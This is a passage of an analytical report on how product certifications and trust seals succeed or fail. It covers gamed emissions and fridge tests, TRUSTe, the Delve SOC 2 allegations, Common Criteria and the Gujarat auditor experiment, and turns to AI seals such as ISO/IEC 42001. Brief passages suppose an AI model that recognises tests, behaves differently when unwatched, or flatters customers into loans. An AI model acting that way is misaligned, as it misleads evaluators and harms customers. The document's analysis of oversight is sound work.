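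The ICCT compared official figures with fuel records for more than a million cars, collected from drivers' websites, leasing companies and motoring magazines. New cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and about 39% more in 2017. The average new car's official emissions fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 119, or 30%. If those gaps held across the EU, emissions on the road fell from about 184 grams to 165, or 10%, and two-thirds of the official improvement occurred only in the laboratory.

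This has several causes. Test rules let manufacturers fully charge the battery beforehand and choose favourable tyres, and the air conditioning stayed off. The rules also gave too much credit to some technologies that do save fuel. A system that stops the engine at traffic lights saves fuel in a city, but the car stood still for nearly a quarter of the official cycle, a larger share than in most people's driving. Fitting such a system therefore both improved the car and exploited the test.

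The fridge, diesel and CO2 cases work the same way. The firm knows the test in advance and the test stays the same, so the firm can look for the cheapest way to pass, and the result doesn't show which way it chose. The more closely the test resembles ordinary use, the better the result reflects real quality. Most of what a firm does to improve a fridge's test result also helps in the kitchen, because a fridge does much the same thing in both places. Driving varies far more than cooling, so carmakers had more room to improve the figure without improving the car.

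Five years before the Volkswagen scandal, GAO cited findings by the magazine Consumer Reports and by Department of Energy inspectors that fridge manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. An AI model may recognise a test without being programmed to, which makes the problem harder to find by reading the developer's files.

### What the repairs achieved

Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* describes how the agencies tightened Energy Star approval after GAO's covert test, though the EPA had plans to bring in independent laboratories before GAO published its report. Manufacturers objected to the burden. Houde describes the outcome as a hybrid, in which some products or manufacturers need third-party certification and others can still submit a list of models.

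An invented clock should no longer be certified where an outside laboratory has to handle the product. The effect of this testing on real products is much harder to measure, because GAO tested applications and not the goods in shops, so there is no earlier failure rate to compare with a later one. Independent testing also does nothing to reduce bunching, because it can confirm that a fridge meets the threshold but gives the manufacturer no reason to exceed it.

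The first Trump administration proposed replacing Energy Star's public funding with a licence fee on manufacturers. Houde estimates that manufacturers would pass almost the whole fee on to shoppers, that sales of certified fridges would fall slightly, and that society would be slightly worse off than with public funding. The estimate does not cover whether certifiers become more lenient when their clients pay them, which an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested directly. Public funding also has a weakness, because a government can lose interest in its label. American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star* discusses a New York Times report that the EPA planned to close the programme in a reorganisation.

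In September 2017, Europe began requiring new diesel and petrol models to pass an emissions test on ordinary roads, with a portable analyser on the exhaust. The trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes town, country and motorway driving. Two years later the rule covered all new cars. Traffic, weather and the route make every trip different, so engineers can't tune a car to one fixed test sequence.

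In 2014 the ICCT reported that 15 modern diesels measured on the road emitted on average about seven times the EU's laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, or some 560 milligrams. The EU's road test at first allowed 2.1 times the limit, or 168 milligrams, and later 1.43 times, or about 114. In later road measurements, diesels approved under the new rules were much cleaner than their predecessors. The test still covers only certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and emissions can rise outside them, but it covers far more of ordinary driving than the old laboratory cycle did.

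The fix for CO2 testing was weaker. In 2017 the EU introduced a longer and faster laboratory cycle, which at first narrowed the gap between official and real-world emissions. The ICCT found that this gap was 7.7% for German combustion-engine cars registered in 2018 and 14.1% for those registered in 2022. Even a better test starts to lose accuracy once manufacturers learn it, if the test stays the same.

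Plug-in hybrids had the worst figures. The EU now requires new cars to carry meters that record the fuel they burn, and the European Commission reported in 2024 that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted about three and a half times their official CO2 on the road. The official figure assumed that owners charged the battery much more often than they do. The EU changed that assumption for new models from 2025, which it could do because the meters had collected evidence from ordinary use. Repeating the laboratory test would not have supplied that evidence.

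These fixes worked best when the examiner measured the product in use, under conditions its maker couldn't fully predict. For AI seals, this would mean sampling a system's real decisions after a customer has installed it.

### What EU law now requires of green labels

These cases all involve an official test, but many green labels have none. A 2020 study for the European Commission examined 150 environmental claims about products sold in the EU and judged 53% vague, misleading or unfounded. The law firm Pinsent Masons puts the share with no support at about 40%. Almost half of the EU's 230 ecolabels have very weak verification or none, according to *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* by the EEB, a federation of environmental groups.

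The EU planned two laws in response, and one has survived. The Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, adopted in 2024, has applied since 27 September 2026. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) reports that the directive stops companies from using generic claims such as "eco-friendly" without evidence. The directive also bans companies from calling a product "climate neutral" on the basis of paying for emission cuts elsewhere.

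Its rules on labels go further, and a company may no longer award itself a sustainability label it invented. Unless a public authority set up the label, it must rest on a certification scheme that is open to all traders on fair terms, publishes its requirements, can suspend the label, and has an independent third party monitor compliance. The directive covers any voluntary "trust mark" that promotes a product or business by its environmental or social characteristics. A seal advertising that an AI system treats people equally could arguably qualify, but the rules are too new for courts to have settled the point.

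The directive addresses the problem that GAO exposed, labels that nobody checks. It doesn't address the Volkswagen problem, because a product can still pass only under test conditions even when an independent body applies the test faithfully. The trader may also still pay the body that monitors it. National governments are responsible for enforcement, and EEB complains that too many of them have been late in writing the directive into their own law.

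The second law, the Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023, would have required companies to support each environmental claim with recognised scientific evidence. An accredited independent body would have had to verify the claim and any label before the company used them, and national authorities would have had to approve new private labels. European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* records that Parliament backed its version in March 2024 by 467 votes to 65. One of the two members who led Parliament's work on it was Andrus Ansip, the former Commission vice-president who had promoted ethical AI.

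Negotiations with the member states over the Green Claims Directive collapsed in June 2025. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal because its procedures were "overly complex". Two days later the Commission announced that it intended to do so (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025)). A Commission spokesperson objected to the burden on 30 million very small firms, Fashion Dive reported. The Commission's proposal had already exempted such firms from some requirements, and the member states had added a simpler procedure for less complex claims.

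The proposal stayed formally pending for another year. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes to withdraw draft laws that failed to win enough support. According to WKÖ (2026), the Austrian chamber of commerce, these include the Green Claims Directive. WKÖ welcomed its end because the directive would have meant "enormous" extra work for retailers. Companies in the EU can therefore still make a specific green claim without anyone checking it first, leaving national authorities, competitors or consumer groups to challenge it afterwards.

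## Cybersecurity and privacy seals and whether paid certifiers refuse anyone

The EU's new rules on green labels require independent monitoring, but the company that wants the label may still pay the monitor. Website operators and software companies have bought seals on similar terms since the late 1990s. Outsiders have been able to check several of these seals, so there is some evidence of what paid certifiers approve.

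### The sites that TRUSTe certified

TRUSTe, founded in 1997, charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal to show on their sign-up and payment pages. Microsoft and eBay displayed it. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed seals like this as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, worked out when a seal should make a sensible user trust a site more. Trustworthy sites have to get it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

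P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A seal can fail the condition even when most of its holders are trustworthy. Suppose 90 of 100 sites are trustworthy, and 9 of those 90 and 2 of the other 10 hold a seal. Then 2 of the 11 sealed sites, or 18%, are untrustworthy, compared with 10% of all sites, so a user who knew these figures would treat the seal as a warning.

To find out which sites really were trustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. Its robots gave each web form a separate email address and counted the messages that came back. They also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' membership lists:

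| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Part of the gap could arise because sites that buy seals may be more likely to have forms and downloads, which give them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than a static page has. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

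BBBOnline belonged to the Better Business Bureau, an American network of local business associations. It required applicants to join their local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Edelman attributes the better result to this stricter review, but the evidence is weak. A random sample of 287 sites would include about seven untrustworthy ones on average, and would include three or fewer by chance about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnline turns negative, though it isn't statistically significant either.

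BBBOnline had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006. This fits the theory that when applicants pay for certification, a strict certifier loses business to a lenient one, although BBBOnline's slowness may have put off careful firms too.

TRUSTe seldom punished anyone after certification. Edelman cites two revocations in its first ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The 3.4% covers all members, and the 5.4% only the popular ones.) Edelman had no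 ratings from the earlier years and assumed that sites' practices hadn't changed, so the trend is only suggestive. It fits the idea that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit while users were slow to notice.

### What TRUSTe said, and what the FTC found

TRUSTe (2006) responded to a first version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. If the 12% figure is right, TRUSTe did refuse some applicants, but that doesn't show whether it refused the right ones.

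Edelman had named four certified sites that most users would want to avoid. One, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single email address given to it drew 485 messages a week. TRUSTe replied that Maxmoolah and another of the four had since left the programme, that its website had listed a third by mistake, and that the fourth would have to submit its software for a new review. Edelman noted in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for more than 13 months. Carolyn Hodge, defending TRUSTe in the comments under its reply, wrote that some companies had left the programme because Edelman had pointed them out.

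TRUSTe had a reasonable point about the standard for judging the sites it certified. Its rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or whether it could offer advertising software, so a site could bombard people with both and still deserve its certificate. But few users knew that. Much of the TRUSTe record fits the second kind of failure described by Cihon and colleagues, in which the holder meets every criterion but the criteria don't cover what matters.

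In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement over its allegation that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked every certified company each year, but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and said it had missed fewer than a tenth of the reviews due. The FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999, and it took 15 years to bring a case against the best-known one. Because the case was about a broken promise on procedure, the FTC did not have to show that any certified site had mistreated its users.

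### Who writes a SOC 2 report

Large American customers commonly ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report before they hand over data. An accounting firm writes the report after checking the supplier's security measures, such as limits on who can log in. A Type I report covers the design of those measures on one date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says even a Type II report was never a guarantee of security.

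The supplier describes its own systems, lists its security measures and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor designs the tests, records the results and signs an opinion. If someone else writes the tests and results, that opinion is not based on the auditor's own work.

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. In *Delve*, published on 19 March 2026, the anonymous author DeepDelver (2026) says they work for a former customer of the company and investigated it with users at other customers. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, supplied ready-made evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and sent nearly all its recent clients to two audit firms that signed whatever they received.

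DeepDelver's main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in it and searched them for distinctive sentences. One sentence about security software on devices appeared in 493, and another, with a grammatical mistake, in 492. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents because there had been none, with the same word missing each time. They also all stated that the client had made no significant changes to its key people during the period. If each company had only a 5% chance of such a change, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be less than two in a million.

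In December, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, told customers that the claims were false and that human error had made the spreadsheet public. Kaushik later blamed a targeted cyberattack and a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Delve also says that independent auditors issue the final reports and that the whole industry uses similar templates. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report."

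That statement may well be true, but it doesn't answer the accusation that other people signed what Delve had written. Shared templates would explain identical descriptions of security measures, but not identical test results. Delve's best defence is that the leaked files were drafts, which an auditor could still have checked and corrected.

Fewer facts are undisputed. The spreadsheet was Delve's own, since Kaushik calls it "our audit tracking spreadsheet". Kaushik apologised that Delve "fell short", offered every active customer a free new audit, dropped some audit firms and stopped all automation that touched auditors' work. No public finding has established that Delve or the auditors committed fraud.

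### What followed for Delve's customers and auditors

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that three well-known customers, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced they were moving to rival platforms. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. Development Corporate reports that Accorp, one of the two audit firms, has denied any affiliation with Delve.

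ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes a Texas lawsuit that names Delve as a defendant over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models. Attackers got in through LiteLLM, a software library whose SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates came through Delve. The plaintiffs claim that those certificates were based on fabricated evidence. They still have to show that this contributed to the breach, and Mercor itself was not a Delve customer. No court had found any defendant liable as of April 2026.

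The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) relies on peer review, in which one firm's accountants examine another's work. This happens once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A new audit firm can therefore sell reports for some time before anyone inspects one, as Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out.

*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes the AICPA's response. In May, the AICPA told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk looks high, they may compare about five, and identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests count as a breach of professional standards. In November it proposed changes to the criteria auditors use to judge a company's security, with comments open until mid-January. The changes would affect what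 auditors look for, but the company being audited would still hire the auditor.

Anyone who compared a few Delve reports would have noticed the repeated text, but SOC 2 reports are confidential, so each customer's buyers saw one at a time. Edelman could test the TRUSTe seal from outside only because TRUSTe published its list of members.

DeepDelver writes that quite a few of their employer's large customers never opened its report, while stricter ones asked for proof and delayed deals until they got it. The employer also knew that the security policies it had adopted were inaccurate, but kept quiet because it wanted the sales. In that account, the client, the platform and the auditor all gained from an easy pass, and the only people with a reason to object were the buyers, many of whom didn't read the report.

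### How Common Criteria tests a product against its maker's own claims

Governments have tried to do better with Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The maker writes a "security target", which sets out what the product protects, against whom and under what assumptions. A commercial laboratory, licensed by a national authority and paid by the maker, checks the product against that document, and the national authority issues the certificate. The evaluation levels, from 1 to 7, measure how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product, so a product at level 4 isn't necessarily safer than one at level 2.

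Windows 2000 earned a level 4 certificate in 2002. The requirements behind it were written for a well-managed community of non-hostile users and covered only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate but nearly irrelevant to the people who bought the product, because most computers running Windows 2000 were on the internet, where users could not be assumed to be non-hostile.

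The maker also picks the laboratory. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that a maker will look for whichever laboratory asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest. Member governments recognise each other's certificates, so the maker can also choose a laboratory abroad. In 2014 these governments generally limited this recognition to level 2 and to products tested against jointly agreed requirements, which suggests they had doubts about relying on each other's deeper evaluations.

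*Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two widely used British card terminals. Such terminals are supposed to keep a customer's PIN secret and wipe their keys if anyone tampers with them. The researchers tapped the line between card and terminal with a paper clip in one model and a needle in the other. The banks' trade association had described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, but the terminals had never gone through the official British certification body. There was therefore no public report, and the association would not name the laboratory.

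*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces the banks' approach to certification back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense by a group led by computer scientist Willis Ware. A military buyer that certifies a computer for its own use suffers if its certification is wrong. In card payments, makers and banks arrange the certification, but a cardholder or shop may end up paying for the fraud.

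Murdoch, Bond and Anderson also helped show in 2010 that a thief could use a stolen card without knowing its PIN. A small device between the card and the terminal made the terminal record a correct PIN while the card behaved as if the shop had taken a signature. The weakness lay in how the parts worked together, so a laboratory testing one part against its own specification would be unlikely to find it.

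Smart-card chips are the strongest evidence for Common Criteria. Laboratories attack them physically, share new methods of attack, and test at assurance levels 5 and 6. The banks and governments that buy the chips also lose money or reputation when one fails. Most experts regard certified chips as much harder to break than ordinary ones. Yet in 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that certified Infineon chips had for years generated encryption keys that an attacker could work out. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. The cause was a mathematical flaw that capable evaluators had missed, not fraud as with the PIP implants that TÜV Rheinland certified.

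### Cyber Essentials and the claims that certified firms don't make

Some seals have a better record. The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations from common, unsophisticated attacks. It requires firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, access controls and malware protection. At the basic level, the organisation answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an outside assessor marks it. Cyber Essentials Plus adds hands-on tests of a sample of devices. Both certificates expire after a year, and the government requires certification for some of its contracts.

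The controls themselves help. Researchers at Lancaster University reported in 2015 that the five controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of the 200 known vulnerabilities they studied, which attackers could exploit over the internet in small firms' networks. The study didn't assess certification, though, and an assessor who reads a questionnaire can't be sure that the applicant has put the controls in place.

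The government's most quoted figure is that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The official 2024 impact evaluation relied heavily on surveys of certified organisations, about four in five of which said they were confident in the protection. The claims figure is better evidence than these surveys because insurers have money at stake. But careful organisations are more likely to apply for certification, and they would have made fewer claims anyway.

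Selection alone can produce a very large gap in claims between certified and uncertified firms. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless ones 10%, whether or not they are certified. If nine in ten certified firms are careful but only one in ten uncertified firms are, the claim rate is 1.9% for certified firms and 9.1% for the others, a difference of 79%. Selection could also raise the claim rate of certified firms, because firms that certify to win government contracts may attract more attackers.

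Edelman's condition still holds in this example. Careful firms hold the certificate much more often than careless ones, so a buyer who prefers certified suppliers will get safer ones. The 92% is fairly good evidence that Cyber Essentials distinguishes careful firms from careless ones, which TRUSTe's seal failed to do, but weak evidence that it makes firms safer.

St James's Place, a British wealth manager, comes closer to testing whether certification improves security. It required the roughly 2,800 advice businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, so the results were not limited to careful firms that chose to certify. It reported that security incidents fell by about 80%. There was no comparison group, and the company may have tightened other things at the same time, but a fall that large is hard to explain without some effect from the controls.

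Under the scheme, small British organisations that certify everything they run can get cyber insurance with the certificate at no extra charge. This affects the certifier's incentives because someone involved in the scheme loses money when a certificate is worthless, which was never true of TRUSTe.

### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has labelled internet-connected devices such as cameras and door locks since 2020. The label shows one to four stars:

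| Level | What the maker has to show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basics such as no shared default password, and security updates | The maker declares it, with supporting evidence |
| 2 | Security considered throughout design and development | The maker declares it, with supporting evidence |
| 3 | No known serious weaknesses in the software | An approved laboratory analyses the software |
| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | An approved laboratory tries to break in |

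The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but home routers must reach level 1. A label lasts at most three years, and only while the maker supplies security updates.

A shopper who sees four stars knows that somebody tried to break into the device, which a single pass mark would not show. The grades also let the maker of a cheap camera earn a lower grade for fixing its default password, without implying that a laboratory has examined the camera. At the upper levels the maker still pays the laboratory, but the agency, which has no fee at stake, decides on the label.

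Finland agreed to recognise Singapore's labels in 2021, Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. A Finnish label counts as level 3 in Singapore and a German one as level 2, so the agencies can use the levels to match schemes of different strictness. Recognition gives each agency a reason to monitor the others, since a foreign label that proved worthless would embarrass every agency that had accepted it. Such monitoring is more plausible among four agencies, each able to test any product on the list, than among the 27 countries that share the CE mark.

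There is little public evidence on whether attackers break into level 4 devices less often than unlabelled ones. The basic requirements probably do some good however buyers interpret the stars, because they address default passwords, which have been one of the main ways criminals take over cameras and routers.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

None of these records shows what would have happened if somebody else had chosen and paid the checker. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that does show this.

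Factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The rules already included the kinds of safeguard that reformers often propose, limiting how many factories an auditor could take on and how many years in a row it could serve the same one.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories in and around two cities, and chose about half at random for a new system with several changes:

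1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers returned to some factories soon afterwards to repeat the measurements, and the auditors knew this could happen.
4. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The other factories stayed under the old system, and engineers repeated some of their measurements too. Auditors reported that only 7% of these factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, much as fridges cluster at the Energy Star threshold, but the factories hadn't done anything to meet the limit.

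Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly for the factories in the new one. They used the same instruments but reported differently depending on who hired them and whether anyone would check, so the old results didn't come from a few dishonest firms or from a lack of skill.

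The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with how widely readings vary between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. A bad result in a TRUSTe or SOC 2 audit carries no comparable penalty, so better auditing alone might achieve less there.

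The experiment combined random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, so it can't show how much of the effect came from each. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same team, found that sending government inspectors to the factories more often barely changed average emissions. The extra visits led to more citations but few additional heavy penalties, because the inspectors were already good at finding the worst offenders.

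Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015. The whole design could be copied for AI where a checker can rerun a test, for example by giving a second laboratory the same hiring software and a fresh set of applications. It would be much harder to copy for certificates that cover a company's procedures, because two honest auditors can reach different opinions about a risk assessment, and there is no physical measurement to repeat, as there is with a chimney's emissions.

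## What AI trust seals check and whether buyers notice

Most AI seals certify how a company manages its AI, and their checkers never run the system. A few newer schemes do run it.

### National seals and their first holders

Malta opened its AI certification programme in 2019 and aimed for it to be the first national one in the world. OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI policies, now lists it as inactive and complete. The entry does not give the number of certificates issued.

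Denmark's D-seal covers a whole company, not only its AI. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as a label for IT security and responsible use of data. The number of criteria depends on the company's size, business model, use of data and effect on people. A small accountancy firm would therefore have to meet fewer criteria than UNIwise, a seal holder that supplies an online exam platform.

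Singapore's AI Verify, software that companies use to check their own systems, is barely a seal. Its report covers eleven principles, including transparency, fairness and human oversight. The framework sets no pass mark, and the government doesn't vouch for the result. This leaves a company little to advertise on a badge, but a customer who gets the report can read test results, which few seals provide.

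South Korea has a certificate called AI+, which covers how a company manages its AI. *The AI Trust Mark* (Fernández Peñalver, 2026) describes how the Norwegian testing firm Nemko brought its own mark to Korea with the standards association behind AI+. Samsung was the first organisation to hold Nemko's mark. Fernández Peñalver, who works for Nemko, says that companies with customers abroad want a mark that people recognise there. This is a sales pitch, but the fact that South Korea's best-known exporter chose a foreign mark gives some reason to doubt that a national seal will sell exports.

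Austria has two seals. The Know Center, a research centre in Graz, presented one in September 2026. Its chief executive, Oliver Bernecker, made the familiar argument that Europe and Austria can hardly match the global AI companies in size and capital, so their chance lies where quality, safety and trustworthiness become a competitive advantage (APA-OTS's *Erstes Gütesiegel für vertrauenswürdige KI vorgestellt* (2026), a press release).

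The seal's criteria partly reflect the brand. Know Center's *Trustworthy AI* (2026), the rulebook for the seal, covers data protection and security, fairness and explainability, human oversight, sustainability and "digital humanism", but also economic viability and digital sovereignty. The digital sovereignty criterion requires the research to take place in Europe and the provider to be a European company, so an identical system from a laboratory in Toronto would not meet it. Buyers may have good reasons to care about this, but it has no bearing on whether the system treats people fairly.

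The first AI system to receive the seal was a prototype assistant for local government, commissioned by the Austrian Association of Cities and still being tested by about 300 municipal employees. The city of Graz followed in October with the AI platform that its own staff use, according to Sommersacher in *Haus Graz KI-Plattform erhält Gütesiegel „Trustworthy AI“ des Know Center*. Both holders are public bodies that got the seal for AI they use themselves. They have no competitors to outsell, so the seal didn't bring them a label premium in the ordinary sense.

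The other Austrian seal, TRUSTED AI, comes from TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the certification company TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the University of Linz (APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026)). The standards ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 belong to no country's brand. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and comes from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In October 2026 the American accountants' institute AICPA joined AIUC in offering a certificate that, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), combines AIUC-1 with the SOC 2 security report.

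| Scheme | Who checks, and how often | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Malta's programme | A government authority, until the programme ended | Ethical, transparent and socially responsible development |
| Denmark's D-seal | A private organisation with business and consumer backing | The company's IT security and use of data |
| Swiss Digital Trust Label | Outside auditing companies | 43 criteria on a digital service, mostly about security, data handling and policies |
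| Singapore's AI Verify | The company itself | Documents, plus its own tests of the system |
| South Korea's AI+ | The Korea Standards Association | How the company manages its AI |
| TRUSTED AI (Austria) | TÜV Austria, every year for three years | Documents, development methods and the model's results on independent data |
| Know Center seal (Austria) | The Know Center, before the system is finished; the holder then monitors itself for 24 months | Seven criteria, from security to digital sovereignty |
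| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification company, every year for three years | The company's procedures for managing AI |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC tests the agent every quarter, and an auditor examines the company every year | The agent's behaviour, plus policies and safeguards |

A firm seeking a certificate generally pays for it, and under AIUC-1 it also picks its auditor. Only AI Verify avoids this problem, because it has no outside checker to pay.

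It is too early to conclude much from the number of holders. TRUSTIFAI reports "numerous projects" without saying how many ended in a certificate, and the announcements of the two Austrian seals list no refusals or withdrawals. AIUC-1 is easier to follow from outside because the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists holders in a public register (Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* is one entry). Researchers could eventually use such a register to compare certified agents with uncertified ones, as Edelman did for websites certified by TRUSTe.

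### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the AI certificate that corporate buyers meet most often. A company that wants it has to do roughly the following:

1. Decide which of its AI activities the certificate will cover, and whether it develops, supplies or merely uses the AI.
2. Adopt an AI policy, approved by top management, and give named people responsibility for carrying it out.
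3. Assess the risks of its AI, and assess separately how each system could affect individuals, groups and society.
4. Choose safeguards. An annex lists 38 of them, on matters such as the quality and origin of data, event logs, human oversight, incident reports and suppliers. The company writes a statement of which ones it applies and justifies leaving any out.
5. Audit itself, have management review the results, and correct what went wrong.

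An auditor from a certification company reads the applicant's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the applicant does what the documents describe. Shorter audits follow each year, and the full process repeats after three years. Accreditation bodies in turn examine the certification companies. The American one, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for this standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba.

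One of the 38 safeguards requires a company to define how it tests its AI systems and document the criteria it uses, but the company chooses the criteria. Suppose two firms sell hiring software. One decides that a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women is acceptable, measures a gap of 9, and records a pass. The other allows 2 points, measures 3, and records a fault that it has to correct. The second firm's gap is a third the size of the first's, but only the second firm has a fault on record. An auditor could ask the first firm how a 10-point gap fits with its own policy on fairness, and a good one would. But if the firm has a written justification, the standard sets no maximum gap that the auditor could cite against it.

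A certified company can therefore have an unreliable model. It can also have a deceptive one, because the audit doesn't require anyone to check how the model behaves when its developers aren't watching. The standard can still make AI safer indirectly. It calls for incident logs, one of the requirements for which *γ* is plausibly negative in the diverted-effort model, and a manager whose name is on the risk assessment may think harder about launching a dubious product. How much such requirements achieve depends on how seriously the firm takes them, which is also what the buyer hoped to learn from the certificate.

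### The Swiss label's 43 criteria

The Swiss Digital Trust Label has more concrete requirements. The Digital Trust Expert Group's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) sets 14 criteria on security, 9 on data protection, 13 on reliability and 7 on fair treatment of users. Auditing companies check individual services against these criteria.

Many of the security and data criteria would pass the working test for substantive safety work. The service must encrypt data sent over the internet, keep passwords out of its source code, leave consent boxes unticked by default, and report a leak of personal data to the authorities and the people affected within 72 hours. An auditor can verify most of this quickly, and the benefit lasts after the audit because traffic, for example, stays encrypted. In ordinary IT security, features that can be certified are often real improvements.

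This overlap mostly disappears in the AI criteria. The provider must have "specific mechanisms" to assess the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms, policies to review fairness, and a policy for improving reliability after unexpected results. It must make its "best efforts" to stop a model from revealing personal data, and document its best efforts to keep personalised content from reinforcing stereotypes. It must also tell users about the system's limitations and let them request human review of an output. No criterion sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum rate of harmful answers for the model.

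A bank's chatbot could get one in five mortgage questions wrong and still meet those criteria if the provider measures the error rate every month, warns customers that the answers may be unreliable, has a policy for improving them, and offers a call with an adviser. The auditor's best objection would be that another part of the catalogue requires a service to operate "in strict accordance" with its own description, but the provider can avoid this by writing a description that promises little.

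The warning is of some use to the customer, who now knows to ring the adviser. An unreliable chatbot with a clear warning is safer than one advertised as an expert. But providers earn the label by warning customers, not by making the chatbot more reliable, and a warning costs much less.

The catalogue also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate, and gives examples such as disguised advertisements, toying with emotions and making software seem human. Designers choose these features, and auditors can see them on a screen. A model that learned in training to flatter customers into taking out a loan would manipulate them in a similar way, but its wording would vary between conversations, and an auditor who checked only the screen design would miss it.

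### Seals that test the system

TÜV Austria's certificate goes further because it covers the model's results. The audit has 56 categories: 21 on protection against manipulation, 12 on the data, the model and its documentation, 9 on ethics and 14 on data protection. Auditors read the documentation and interview staff, then inspect the model itself. TÜV AUSTRIA sets minimum requirements according to risk and runs statistical tests on independent data samples (TÜV AUSTRIA).

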